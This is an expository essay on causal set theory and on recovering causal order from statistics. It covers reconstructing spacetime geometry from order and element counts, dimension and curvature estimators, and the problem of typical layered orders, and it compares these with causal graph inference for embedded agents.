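# Recovering temporal and causal order from structure alone, with lessons from physics for models of agents

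## What is given and what is to be recovered

In a causal order, one event comes before another if the first can influence the second. This order contains less information than ordinary time because it has no dates or durations and leaves many pairs of events unranked. Some physicists who study quantum gravity, the attempt to bring gravity under quantum theory, start with a causal order and try to rebuild the geometry of spacetime from it, including distances, durations, curvature and even the number of dimensions. Researchers on the foundations of agency, who want a theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, instead start with probabilities and try to recover the causal order.

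Physics, then, takes the order of events as given, whereas the agent task is to recover it. The two problems are easy to confuse because both fields draw this order as dots and arrows that never form a loop. Agent researchers have to infer the arrows, and the wrong arrows can fit the data perfectly well.

### Before, after and neither

A partial order is a relation "before" that is transitive (if x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z) and never circular. It may leave some pairs unordered, with neither element before the other.

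In an example with five events, a to e, a comes before b and c, b and c both come before d, and c comes before e. By transitivity, a also comes before d and e, so seven of the ten pairs are ordered. The other three pairs, b and c, b and e, and d and e, are unordered, which is different from being simultaneous. If unordered events were simultaneous, b and d would both happen at the same moment as e, but b comes before d.

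Relativity produces orders of exactly this kind, because nothing outruns light. A flash of light at an event spreads outwards and, on a diagram with time running upwards, traces a cone. Light arriving at the event from the past traces a second cone below. Sorkin, in *Geometry from order*, an introduction by one of the founders of causal set theory, matches the regions to the order: events in the upper cone come after, events in the lower cone come before, and events outside both are neither. The five events fit into a spacetime with a single dimension of space:

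| Event | Position (light-seconds) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 4 |
| e | 3 | 5 |

One event precedes another when it happens earlier by at least as many seconds as there are light-seconds between them. Event e happens three seconds after c and two light-seconds away, so a signal from c can reach it. It also happens three seconds after b, but four light-seconds away, so even light from b would arrive too late. The table gives d an earlier date than e, but a traveller moving at half the speed of light towards e's side would date e first. All observers agree on the order of the seven ordered pairs, but they can disagree about the other three.

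Although the table used durations, none of this needed them as a starting point. In *Time and causality in quantum gravity*, Anastopoulos (2026) separates order, duration and the moving present, which are usually all called "time". One can know that one event precedes another without assigning a number to the gap. A clock, as usually defined, assigns an interval only to pairs of events in which one precedes the other, so the definition presupposes an order. Anastopoulos also constructs order from clocks. If a clock returns signed numbers, and returns "no reading" for events with no possible contact, then the order is whatever all equivalent clocks have in common. Starting from order is therefore a choice, though it assumes less than starting from clocks.

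### The physicist's data

A causal set is a partial order with only finitely many elements between any two. Causal set theory proposes that spacetime is fundamentally a causal set, and that the smooth spacetime of general relativity is an approximation to it. Finiteness allows the number of elements in a region to represent its volume. Counting points can't do this in a smooth spacetime, because every region contains infinitely many. Sorkin estimates that a region of one cubic centimetre lasting one second contains around 10<sup>139</sup> elements.

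In general relativity, ten numbers at each point describe the geometry. In reasonably well-behaved spacetimes, the causal order fixes all the light cones, which determine nine of these numbers. Counting gives the tenth, the local scale.

In the five-event example, b and c lie between a and d, so the causal diamond from a to d has a volume of two, not counting its end points. A link is an ordered pair with nothing in between. The example has five links (a to b, a to c, b to d, c to d, c to e), and the remaining two relations follow from them. The causal set can be written as a five-by-five grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the row's event precedes the column's.

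To get causal sets whose geometry they already know, physicists use sprinkling. Eichhorn, Gamito and Stokes (2026), in *Towards black-hole horizons and geodesic focusing in causal sets*, describe the procedure. They scatter points at random over a finite region of a known spacetime, with the same average density ρ per unit of spacetime volume everywhere. The chance that a region of volume V receives exactly n points follows the Poisson distribution:

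$$P(n) = \frac{(\rho V)^n}{n!}\, e^{-\rho V}$$

Next they use the light cones to work out which points precede which, and then they discard the spacetime. Crossing out the position and time columns in the table above and keeping only the seven ordered pairs would do the same on a small scale.

A regular grid fails because, in relativity, the match between the number of points and the volume of a region would depend on the observer's motion. Surya (2019), in *The causal set approach to quantum gravity*, gives the example of a causal diamond that contains seven grid points. For a fast-moving observer, the same grid is stretched, and a diamond of the same shape and volume can contain none. Random scattering keeps the match for every observer on average, but the count fluctuates. A region that should hold 100 points typically holds 100 give or take 10.

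Sprinkling starts from a spacetime, so it cannot explain where spacetime comes from. *A Generating Polynomial for Convex Subsets of Posets* (2026) lists this as a drawback, and Eichhorn and colleagues regard sprinkling as a temporary tool that a quantum law for causal sets would make obsolete. It is still very useful for the recovery task because it produces test problems with known answers. Sprinkled causal sets are unrepresentative, though, because most causal sets, as Surya explains, correspond to no spacetime of any dimension.

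### The agent researcher's data

Here the data are a set of variables and the probabilities of their values, not a grid of ones and zeros. A variable is a question about the world with one answer in each possible state, so it sorts the possible states into groups, one per answer.

The clues to order lie in conditional independence. Suppose someone on an island records for 200 days whether it is windy, whether the ferry is late and whether a market stall is closed (the numbers are invented):

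| | Late, closed | Late, open | On time, closed | On time, open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Calm | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
| All days | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 | 200 |

The stall is closed on half of all days, but on 68 of the 100 days when the ferry is late. News of a late ferry therefore raises the probability of a closed stall from 50 to 68 per cent. Among windy days alone, the stall is closed on 80 out of 100, and on 64 of the 80 with a late ferry, which is again 80 per cent. On calm days the figure is 20 per cent with or without a late ferry. Once the wind is known, the ferry says nothing more about the stall: the two are independent given the wind. As a formula, for every combination of values x, y and z,

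$$P(x, z)\,P(y, z) = P(x, y, z)\,P(z)$$

For late ferries, closed stalls and windy days the counts give 80 × 80 = 64 × 100.

A causal graph can account for such a pattern. It has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no cycles. Each variable depends only on the variables with arrows into it and on its own noise. The obvious graph for the island has one arrow from wind to ferry and another from wind to stall. Ferry and stall are independent once the wind is known because there is no arrow between them.

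Causal graphs and causal sets are closely related. *Charting causal set configuration space with graph observables* (2026) notes that adding every relation implied by transitivity to a finite causal graph always produces a causal set. But going from the graph to the order loses information. Suppose the five elements a to e are variables and the five links are arrows. An extra arrow straight from a to d would leave the order unchanged, because a already comes before d. It would change the statistics, because a would then generally give further information about d even when b and c are known, which it does not do without the extra arrow.

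Precedence in spacetime also means less than an arrow in a causal graph. It means only that one event could have influenced another, while an arrow means that it did. In a correct causal graph of physical events, every arrow should follow the spacetime order, but many pairs of events in that order will have no arrow between them.

### Agents without an outside

An embedded agent is part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this with a man playing a video game, who sits outside the game, acts on it only through the controller, sees it only through the screen, and can hold all of it in his head. An embedded agent has no such clearly defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its world and made of the same kind of parts, it can reason about and alter itself, and its choice is itself a fact about the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded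 Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the point about size by proving that, for agents that run as programs inside a simulated environment, an agent's number of internal states limits its capacity.

The standard ideal of a rational agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a reasoner that weighs up every environment a computer could generate. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the environments the first one considers, so the usual guarantees do not apply.

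AIXI is also given its order, because it interacts with the world in numbered rounds, each an action followed by an observation. An embedded agent has no such rounds. It needs to know which facts depend on its choice, and it could not learn this from a clock alone, because one event can precede another without causing it, as a barometer's fall precedes a storm. Some of those facts, such as the agent's own forecast of what the choice will lead to, seem both to influence the choice and to depend on it. Stipulating that causes precede their effects, an option that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* mentions, would assume the order that is to be recovered.

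### Where the two tasks came from

*Spacetime from causality* (2020) traces the physics side to Alfred Robb, who proved in 1914 that causal precedence alone fixes the geometry of special relativity. In the 1920s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to go further and define time order itself through causation. Critics objected that this was circular, because his test for telling cause from effect already relied on knowing which came first. Zeeman (1964), in *Causality Implies the Lorentz Group*, showed that every rearrangement of the events of flat spacetime that preserves causal order is a combination of shifts, rotations, changes of the observer's velocity and uniform rescalings. Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed causal sets in 1987. Pearl and Garrabrant are in effect still working on Reichenbach's problem. Pearl (2013), in *A Theory of Inferred Causation*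 (a title Pearl and Verma had already used in 1991), credits a 1987 paper by George Rebane and Judea Pearl with the method of inferring causal relations from undated statistics. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, tried to do without a ready-made list of variables, replacing the graph with a way of writing the set of possible states as a product.

### Four questions for any recovery

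The two tasks differ in what one must assume, what one recovers, how much stays ambiguous, and how one would notice that the recovery had failed.

The physicist assumes that the complete order is given, without errors. The agent researcher starts with probabilities, but Garrabrant argues that Pearl's method also depends heavily on a second input, the choice of variables. If the variables are chosen badly, the researcher can carry out every later step correctly and still be reasoning about the wrong things. The method also assumes faithfulness, meaning that independences in the data come from the causal structure and not from numerical coincidence.

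The physicist recovers a geometry, while the agent researcher recovers an order of dependence. It is a further claim that this order agrees with time as clocks measure it. The forum post *why do minimal bayes nets often correspond to causal models* quotes Pearl's conjecture that in most natural phenomena "the physical time coincides with at least one statistical time". A statistical time is, roughly, an ordering of the variables that agrees with a simplest causal graph for the data.

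Order without counting leaves the local scale of spacetime undetermined. Causal set theorists conjecture that adding counting leaves only differences too small for the grain of the set, and Surya reports growing evidence for this but no full proof. Even if the conjecture is false, two candidate spacetimes for the same causal set would agree about which element came first. Causal graphs that fit the same data, however, can disagree about which variable comes first. For example, the island's numbers fit a graph in which wind delays the ferry and closes the stall, but they fit equally well if the late ferry causes the wind and the wind closes the stall.

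In physics, failure can in principle be detected, because an order can turn out to match no spacetime, although Eichhorn and colleagues say that a complete set of tests for this is still missing. With causal graphs, failure can go undetected. The 200 days of records are consistent with the ferry causing the wind. To test this, someone would have to hold the ferry at the dock on a calm morning and see whether the wind picked up.

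## Rebuilding spacetime geometry from causal order and counts

Zeeman's theorem covers flat spacetime, where there is no gravity. Gravity tilts the light cones and changes their width from place to place. Hawking, King and McCarthy in 1976, and Malament in 1977, proved that even with gravity, under mild conditions, the order of events fits only one arrangement of light cones.

### What order alone determines

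Suppose someone pairs off the events of two spacetimes so that x comes before y in one exactly when x's partner comes before y's partner in the other. Hawking, King and McCarthy assumed in addition that the pairing keeps nearby events nearby. As *Spacetime from causality* recounts, they proved that the pairing must then be smooth and that the two metrics (the tables of numbers that give distances and durations at each event) can differ only by a positive factor, which may vary from event to event:

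$$g' = \Omega^2 g$$

Malament showed that the assumption about nearness is unnecessary if both spacetimes are past- and future-distinguishing, meaning that no two events have the same past and no two have the same future. One of these properties alone is not enough. The combined result, the Hawking–King–McCarthy–Malament theorem, also requires at least three dimensions, including time.

Two later results extended the theorem. The original proofs used the relation "a signal slower than light can go from x to y". Surya credits Levichev with showing in 1987 that the causal order, which also includes signals at the speed of light, is sufficient. The theorem also assumed that the two spacetimes have the same number of dimensions. Parrikar and Surya (2011), in *Causal Topology in Future and Past Distinguishing Spacetimes*, proved that this is true of any two distinguishing spacetimes with the same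 causal order.

*Towards Point-Free Spacetimes* (2024) breaks the proof into steps. In a distinguishing spacetime, the order determines which sets of events are continuous paths of something moving slower than light, so a pairing that preserves the order also preserves these paths. Malament proved that a pairing that preserves these paths in both directions preserves nearness. Close to any event, the light rays that leave it form the boundary of its future, so the pairing also preserves light rays. By Hawking's part of the theorem, a pairing that preserves both nearness and light rays is smooth and preserves the metric up to the factor Ω².

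This argument relies on comparing two fully specified spacetimes and gives no method for calculating a metric from a list of which events precede which. Malament told the philosophers Wüthrich and Huggett in 2013 that nobody knew whether one could define the geometry explicitly in terms of the order.

The distinguishing condition rules out spacetimes with closed loops in time, or with paths that come arbitrarily close to closing. All the events on a closed loop have the same past and the same future, so they are indistinguishable in the causal order. In the extreme case, every event precedes every other. Any pairing of events then preserves the order, as Malament points out in *Classical General Relativity*, and the order contains no useful information. General relativity permits such spacetimes. The philosopher John Earman argued in 1972 that there was no good reason to dismiss them as unphysical,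 and concluded that causal relations are too weak a basis for spacetime geometry in general. Wüthrich and Huggett accept the objection but see two possible responses. Many of these spacetimes divide into patches that are each distinguishing, and order can determine the geometry of each patch. Causal set theorists can also reply that they are proposing a new theory, which doesn't have to reproduce every spacetime that general relativity allows.

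### Why two dimensions are too few

With one dimension of space, two light-ray coordinates, u = t + x and v = t − x, can replace an event's time t and position x. One event comes before another when neither its u nor its v is larger than the other event's. Relabelling u with one increasing function and v with another therefore preserves the order. *Product posets and causal automorphisms of the plane* (2011) proves that these relabellings, together with swapping u and v, are the only changes that preserve the order of the flat plane, and *A characterization of causal automorphisms on two-dimensional Minkowski spacetime* (2013) quotes the same result from earlier work.

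This freedom is enough to make equal elapsed times unequal. In the five-event example, a has light-ray coordinates (0, 0), d has (4, 4) and e has (8, 2). The time that elapses for an unaccelerated traveller between two ordered events is the square root of the gap in u times the gap in v. This is 4 seconds both from a to d and from a to e. Replacing every u by its square, with a minus sign where u is negative, keeps the same seven pairs ordered but changes the elapsed times to 8 seconds and about 11.3 seconds. In a flat spacetime of three or more dimensions, equal times stay equal, because by Zeeman's theorem the only change of scale that preserves the order there is a uniform one.

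The squaring also shrinks the scale to zero along the line u = 0, where event a lies, so the new pairing violates the theorem's conclusion, which requires the factor Ω² to be positive everywhere. In two dimensions, only two light rays pass through an event, and a pairing can stretch them independently. With more dimensions, there are infinitely many, and a pairing has to map all of them to light rays.

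Measuring areas removes the freedom to relabel u and v arbitrarily. If a relabelling must preserve the area of every region, then stretching u by some factor requires shrinking v by the same factor everywhere, which is just the change from one observer's coordinates to another's.

### Nine numbers from order, the tenth from volume

The metric describes the geometry at an event. In four dimensions, it is a symmetric four-by-four table with ten independent entries. The light cone at an event consists of the directions in which the metric gives an elapsed time of zero. Two metrics have the same light cone exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other. The cone therefore determines the nine independent ratios among the ten entries, but not their overall scale.

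Volume supplies the overall size, because multiplying the metric by Ω² multiplies lengths and durations by Ω and four-dimensional volumes by Ω⁴. If a small region has 16 times the volume that a trial metric gives it, all durations there must be twice as long as the trial metric gives. In *Spacetime reconstruction by order and number*, Braun (2025) states the general result that a pairing of two distinguishing spacetimes preserves the whole geometry if it preserves both order and volume.

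The physicist David Finkelstein wrote in 1969 that causal order determines nine of the metric's ten components and volume the tenth. He gave no proof and left out the distinguishing condition. Wüthrich and Huggett note that the claim is false without it. Causal set theorists now use the slogan "order plus number", with number replacing volume.

*Recovering General Relativity from a Planck scale discrete theory of quantum gravity* (2021) stresses that the theorem has no counterpart for curved spaces without time, which have no light cones to define an order. Geometries with more than one time dimension also lack such an order. In Surya's example, which has two dimensions of time and two of space, an arrow can be turned smoothly from future to past while always pointing in a timelike direction, so past and future are indistinguishable even locally.

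### Dimension from the share of ordered pairs

The theorem doesn't provide a method of calculation, so causal set theorists have had to find a procedure for each quantity separately. They typically guess at a quantity that depends only on the order, then work out its average value for sprinklings into a known spacetime. These procedures assume that the causal set came from some spacetime, which has to be checked separately.

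Dimension came first. Jan Myrheim in 1978 and David Meyer in 1988 considered N elements sprinkled into a causal diamond in flat spacetime. An element x precedes all the elements in the smaller diamond between x and the top, and the volume of that diamond depends on the time from x to the top, raised to the power d, where d is the dimension. Adding up over every x gives the expected number R of ordered pairs. The density and the size of the diamond cancel out of the ratio:

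$$\frac{R}{N^2} = \frac{\Gamma(d+1)\,\Gamma(d/2)}{4\,\Gamma(3d/2)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two-dimensional value can be checked by hand. A random pair of elements is ordered when one element has both the smaller u and the smaller v, which happens half the time. There are about N²/2 pairs, so R is about N²/4.

| Dimension | R/N² | Ordered pairs expected among 1,000 elements |
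|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 4/35 | 114,300 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 64/3003 | 21,300 |

Suppose 1,000 elements have 50,000 ordered pairs. Dividing 50,000 by 1,000² gives 1/20, which corresponds to an estimate of four dimensions. This ratio falls as the dimension rises because extra spatial dimensions leave more room for events that can't influence each other.

A count of 80,000 would be harder to interpret because it lies between the values for three and four dimensions. The cause could be curvature, a region that isn't a diamond, chance, or an order that fits no spacetime. Surya warns that the number of ordered pairs fluctuates a lot from one sprinkling to the next, so an estimate from a single causal set can be misleading. In David Reid's 2003 simulations, however, the estimates converged as the sets grew. For small curved diamonds, Roy, Sinha and Surya derived a corrected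 formula in 2013 that also uses the numbers of ordered triples and quadruples.

Dimension is also hard to estimate in small regions. Abajian and Carlip simulated smaller and smaller diamonds in three, four and five dimensions. Many of the smallest were disconnected. After discarding these, they found an estimated dimension close to two in all three cases.

### Elapsed time from the longest chain

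A straight path between two events takes more time, by the traveller's own clock, than any detour. A traveller who zigzags at nearly the speed of light hardly ages. Myrheim therefore proposed measuring the time between two elements of a causal set by the length of the longest chain between them, where a chain is a sequence in which each element precedes the next.

In two dimensions, the length of this chain is a well-known quantity in probability. If we list the N elements of a diamond by increasing u and write down the rank of each one's v, we get a random shuffling of the numbers 1 to N. A chain is a selection of numbers from this list that increases from left to right. For large N, the longest chain has about 2√N elements, so with 10,000 elements in the diamond it has about 200 (in practice slightly fewer). Its length can serve as a clock because the area of a diamond, and so the typical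 N, grows as the square of its duration, which makes √N proportional to the duration.

Brightwell and Gregory proved the general version in 1991. For a diamond of volume V in flat d-dimensional spacetime, sprinkled at density ρ, the average length of the longest chain approaches a constant times (ρV)<sup>1/d</sup> as the density increases. The constant depends only on the dimension, and for three or more dimensions it lies between 1.77 and 2.62.

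In the four-dimensional example with 1,000 elements, the bounds imply that the longest chain has roughly 10 to 15 elements, so adding or removing one element changes the estimated time by 7 to 10 per cent. Counting every element in the diamond gives a more precise estimate. A flat four-dimensional diamond of duration T has volume πT⁴/24, so 1,000 elements at a density of one per unit volume give a duration of about 9.3 units. The count typically fluctuates by 32 elements, or about 3 per cent, but the duration depends on the fourth root of the count, so it varies by less than 1 per cent. Curvature changes the volume of a diamond, so the formula is reliable only when the diamond is small compared with the distances over which spacetime bends.

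### Spatial distance

Two unordered elements have no chain between them, so their distance has to come from elements that are ordered with respect to both. In flat spacetime, the spatial distance between two unordered events p and q equals the shortest time between an event in their common past and an event in their common future, with distance measured in light-seconds and time in seconds. In the five-event example, b and c are two light-seconds apart. A signal that reaches both must set out at least one second earlier, and signals from both can meet one second later at the soonest, so the shortest time is two seconds.

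Brightwell and Gregory tried this definition on causal sets, using the longest chain to measure time. It works in two spacetime dimensions but fails in higher ones. With more than one dimension of space, observers can move at right angles to the line from p to q, and each has a different pair of past and future events that gives the same shortest time, so there are infinitely many such pairs. In a sprinkling, the diamond between a past and a future event sometimes contains almost no elements by chance, and with infinitely many diamonds this is certain to happen somewhere. Taking the minimum selects these nearly empty diamonds, so, as Surya describes it, the answer is always 2, however far apart p and q are.

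David Rideout and Petros Wallden repaired the definition in 2009. They kept only pairs in which at least one element is linked to both p and q, and averaged the time over these pairs instead of taking the minimum. In simulations of three-dimensional flat spacetime, their distance stabilized as the density increased, though it was somewhat too large. It also violates the triangle inequality, so going from p to q through a third element can be shorter than going directly.

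Eichhorn, Surya and Versteegen took a different approach in 2018, measuring distance within a slice of mutually unordered elements that represents space at one moment. For an element above the slice, the part of its past down to the slice forms a cone, and the cone's volume gives the width of its base. They found longer distances by joining short segments and taking the shortest total length. The method works well at distances much larger than the spacing between elements but greatly overestimates distances close to that spacing.

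One might still ask whether times between ordered events contain enough information to determine spatial distances at all. For flat spacetime of any dimension, Hu, Meyer and Meyer (2025), in *Reconstructing Minkowski geometry from causal separations*, proved that they do. In two dimensions their calculation is short. To find the distance between b and c, take one event before both and one after both, each separated from b and from c by the same time s. If B is the time from the earlier event to the later one, then

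$$\text{distance}^2 = B^2 - 4s^2$$

We can use a and d as the reference events. Both are √3 seconds from b and from c, and they are 4 seconds from each other, so the squared distance between b and c is 16 − 12 = 4 and the distance is 2, the correct value. In higher dimensions, four events need not lie in a single plane, so Hu and colleagues add more reference events, all ordered among themselves and at prescribed times from one another. The largest possible number of these events also gives the dimension. Their theorem uses exact times in a continuous spacetime, while a causal set provides only estimates.

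### Curvature: partial measurements

In a curved spacetime, an arrow carried around a small closed loop and kept parallel to itself comes back pointing in a slightly different direction. The Riemann tensor gives this change for loops of every orientation. In four dimensions it has twenty independent components at each event. Averaging some of them gives the Ricci curvature, which determines whether nearby freely falling objects begin to converge. Averaging again gives a single number, the scalar curvature.

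Dionigi Benincasa and Fay Dowker found an estimator for the scalar curvature in 2010. For an element e of a four-dimensional causal set, let N₀ be the number of earlier elements linked to e, N₁ the number with exactly one element in between, and so on. In units set by the density, the estimate is

$$R(e) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{6}}\left[1 - N_0 + 9N_1 - 16N_2 + 8N_3\right]$$

The alternating signs make contributions from far down the past light cone cancel. Because the formula uses only the smallest diamonds, its value at a single element fluctuates enormously. To reduce these fluctuations, Sorkin spread each layer over a range of sizes. Surya reports a proof that the average has the right limit in approximately flat regions of four-dimensional spacetime, but there is still no proof for spacetimes in general.

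In 2026 two groups adapted optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of matter onto another as efficiently as possible. Braun and Li (2026), in *Timelike Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, compare two small discs of space, one a short time after the other along the path of a freely falling observer. They match points of the earlier disc with points of the later one so that the average elapsed time is as long as possible. In flat spacetime this average equals the observer's own elapsed time. Positive Ricci curvature makes it shorter by an amount they calculate, though their theorem concerns smooth spacetimes. Barton, Borza and Röhrig apply the idea directly to causal sets, using causal diamonds instead of discs. Their simulations gave the expected values in three spacetimes of constant curvature.

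### Curvature in full

Madsen (2026), in *Reconstruction of the Riemann tensor from causal order and element counts*, recovers the full Riemann tensor. The method follows the tensor's definition in terms of carrying an arrow around a loop, but everything needed to carry the arrow has to come from the causal set.

The first task is to find which elements are near one another, and elapsed time is a poor guide. For example, one event could happen on Earth and another at a star 100 light-years away, 100 years and one second later. A fast enough traveller could get from one to the other in about 22 hours by their own clock, so by that measure the events look close. Madsen instead compares the events' pasts and futures, by counting the elements that come after one event but not the other, adding those that come before one but not the other, and dividing by the density. For the Earth and the star,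 the total is huge, because the later event's past includes two centuries of the star's history that the Earth event's past does not. The total is small only for elements that are close in every direction.

Next come coordinates. Around a chosen element, Madsen takes a neighbourhood of size r and looks just outside it for d + 1 anchors, a chain of reference elements that are all ordered with respect to everything in the neighbourhood. Counting the elements between two ordered elements gives the time τ between them, as with the finer clock above. Write D for −τ². The law of cosines then turns times into inner products, which contain the lengths of the arrows from the first anchor a₀ to the others and the angles between them:

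$$G_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(a_0,a_i) + D(a_0,a_j) - D(a_i,a_j)\right]$$

Madsen accepts a set of anchors only if the table G has one negative eigenvalue and d − 1 positive ones, matching one time direction and d − 1 space directions, and no eigenvalue is too close to zero. The times from the anchors to any other element in the neighbourhood then give that element's coordinates, much as a satellite receiver works out its position from signal times. These coordinates have errors of order r³ and depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, which can differ between neighbourhoods.

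Madsen uses the elements shared by two neighbourhoods to carry an arrow from one to the other. Each shared element has coordinates in both neighbourhoods, and a least-squares fit finds the linear map and shift that best turn one set of coordinates into the other. The linear part estimates how arrows carry over. The shared elements must be spread out in every direction, or the fit would be unstable. Errors of order r³ in the positions of points spread over a distance r produce an error of order r³/r = r² in the fitted map.

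Curvature turns an arrow carried around a loop by an amount proportional to the loop's area. For a loop of side r, this effect is of order r², the same size as the error from a single step. The error and the effect shrink at the same rate, so using smaller neighbourhoods doesn't help, and one might expect the method to fail.

Madsen solves this by taking small steps around a larger loop. A loop of side H needs a number of steps proportional to H/r. Each step adds an error of order r², so the total error is of order (H/r) × r² = Hr. The effect of curvature is of order H², so the ratio of error to effect is of order r/H, which shrinks as the loop grows. But curvature varies from place to place, so a large loop no longer measures it at one event, which adds a relative error of order H. The two errors balance when r/H = H, so Madsen sets H = √r.

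The table sets every unknown constant to one and uses the relation between step size and density that Madsen needs in four dimensions.

| Step r | Loop side H | Accumulated error Hr | Curvature effect H² | Error ÷ effect | Elements per unit volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10% | about 10<sup>34</sup> |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1% | about 10<sup>66</sup> |
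| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.1% | about 10<sup>98</sup> |

The last column comes from the guaranteed rate. Madsen proves that the error in the curvature is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log(e+\rho)}{\rho}\right)^{1/[2(3d+4)]}$$

where e is the base of natural logarithms. In four dimensions the exponent is 1/32, so halving the guaranteed error takes more than four billion times as many elements. No computer could store such a causal set, although Sorkin's estimate for real spacetime leaves ample room for that many elements. The true error may be much smaller than the guarantee, and Madsen leaves sharper rates and numerical tests to later work. For now the result is a proof that order and counts contain the full curvature, together with an explicit procedure for extracting it, and nobody has yet measured how well the procedure performs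 on a causal set of realistic size.

The procedure also needs inputs from outside the order, namely the dimension, the density and a few fixed thresholds, such as the minimum number of elements in a usable diamond. The proof assumes that the elements lie in a fixed, smooth and causally well-behaved spacetime. It also assumes uniform counting, meaning that the number of elements divided by the density is within a stated tolerance of the true volume, both in every test diamond above a minimum size and in the region as a whole. Madsen shows that random sprinklings meet these counting conditions with a probability that approaches one as the density grows. The procedure leaves out elements near the edge of the sampled region because too much of their past or future is missing.

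### Where the scale comes from

Of these inputs, uniform counting is the hardest to do without. The dimension can be estimated from the order, and the density amounts to a choice of units. But suppose someone sprinkles a flat four-dimensional spacetime unevenly, with the density rising smoothly to 16 times its normal value in one region. The light cones don't change, so the order is still a valid causal set. It is also what an even sprinkling would produce in a curved spacetime where durations in that region are twice as long. A physicist who assumes even sprinkling will reconstruct the curved spacetime, and no test on the order can reveal the mistake.

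The same holds for any inference from order. A list of finishing places in a race is consistent with both a photo finish and gaps of an hour, and telling them apart takes a stopwatch or an assumption about how runners are usually spaced. Patterns of independence have a similar limitation. If the islander had squared each recorded wind speed, every independence among wind, ferry and stall would have survived, but the apparent effect of an extra unit of wind on the ferry's delay would have changed. Independence can at most help to show which variables depend on which. Learning how strong the dependence is, or how long it takes to act, requires measurements on a scale that the independences do not provide.

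## Checking whether an order fits one spacetime, several or none

The dimension formula gives a number for any partial order, including orders that have nothing to do with spacetime. Suppose 1,000 elements form three layers of 250, 500 and 250. For each pair of elements in adjacent layers, a fair coin toss decides whether the lower one comes before the upper one. Nearly every bottom element then comes before every top element, because some middle element almost certainly connects the two. The order has about 187,500 ordered pairs, which corresponds to a dimension of about 2.4. Yet no chain has more than three elements, so a universe with this order would be a vast space that lasts for only three moments.

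A reconstruction therefore assumes that the order came from a spacetime and that no very different spacetime could have produced it equally well.

### Almost every large order has three layers

Daniel Kleitman and Bruce Rothschild proved in 1975 that almost all large partial orders look like the example. Carlip, Carlip and Surya (2022), in *Path integral suppression of badly behaved causal sets*, give the details. A random order on n elements has, with a probability that approaches one as n grows, three layers of about n/4, n/2 and n/4 elements, and each outer element has links to about half of the middle layer. The total number of orders grows as

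$$2^{\,n^2/4 \,+\, 3n/2 \,+\, o(n)}$$

where o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n.

The n²/4 is the number of pairs of elements in neighbouring layers, and each pair may or may not be linked. Two layers of n/2 elements each would also give n²/4 such pairs. Three-layer orders are more common because there are more ways to distribute the elements among the layers, roughly 2<sup>3n/2</sup> against 2<sup>n</sup>. With 100 elements, this makes them about 10<sup>15</sup> times as common as two-layer orders. *Computer Simulations of Causal Sets* (2023) reports that three-layer orders made up over 90 per cent of a random sample at 85 elements.

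Excluding three-layer orders by hand would only leave other layered orders as the most common. Carlip and colleagues rank two-layer orders second and four-layer orders third, while *Charting causal set configuration space with graph observables* ranks four-layer orders second.

A prior (the probabilities someone assigns before seeing any evidence) that treats all orders as equally likely makes it extremely unlikely that an order fits flat spacetime with one dimension of space. Two rankings of the elements, one by each light-ray coordinate, determine such an order, so at most (n!)² of the orders on n numbered elements qualify. For 1,000 elements, that is about 10<sup>5,135</sup> out of 10<sup>75,700</sup>, so this prior gives the whole group less than one chance in 10<sup>70,000</sup>. Raising the odds to even would take as much evidence as correctly predicting more than 230,000 coin tosses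 in a row. The prior matters when the order is only partly known, since someone who knows the complete order doesn't need one. A similar problem arises in quantum theory, where every possible order contributes.

### Tests for a spacetime-like order

Causal set theorists call an order manifoldlike if it very likely came from a sprinkling. This is a stricter requirement than fitting into a spacetime. *Charting causal set configuration space with graph observables* points out that a regular grid fits into flat spacetime, but random sprinkling has no chance of producing one.

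One test is to estimate the dimension in several ways and see whether the answers agree. In the three-layer example, the share of ordered pairs gave a dimension of 2.4. Another method finds the element that best divides a causal diamond into two smaller diamonds, one earlier and one later. In flat spacetime of dimension d, each smaller diamond is half as long as the original and contains a fraction 2<sup>−d</sup> of its elements. In the example, a diamond between a bottom and a top element contains about 125 elements, none of which comes before another, so both smaller diamonds are empty. That would require an infinite dimension.

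Lisa Glaser and Sumati Surya developed a more detailed test. As Madsen describes it, they count how many diamonds of each size a region contains and compare the counts with those expected in a sprinkling of a flat diamond. For 1,000 elements, the averages for flat two-dimensional spacetime are easy to calculate:

| | Three-layer order | Sprinkling, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 187,500 | 250,000 |
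| Pairs with nothing in between (links) | 125,000 | 5,500 |
| Pairs with exactly one element in between | practically none | 4,500 |
| Elements in the longest chain | 3 | just under 60 |

Two thirds of the ordered pairs in the three-layer order are links, compared with about 2 per cent in the sprinkling. Each of the remaining pairs has around 125 elements between its two members. The sprinkling has diamonds of every size, and their number falls gradually as size increases.

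*Charting causal set configuration space with graph observables* tried such statistics on decoys, which were random orders with the same share of ordered pairs as sprinklings. The usual dimension estimate could not tell the two apart. The test used 10,000 orders of each kind, with 2,048 elements each, and measured how often a decoy and a sprinkling differed by less than two typical sprinklings do. For the counts of diamonds by size, this happened in fewer than one in 10<sup>8</sup> pairs. The number of links per element did equally well, and so did the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. These eigenvalues reveal bottlenecks and layers.

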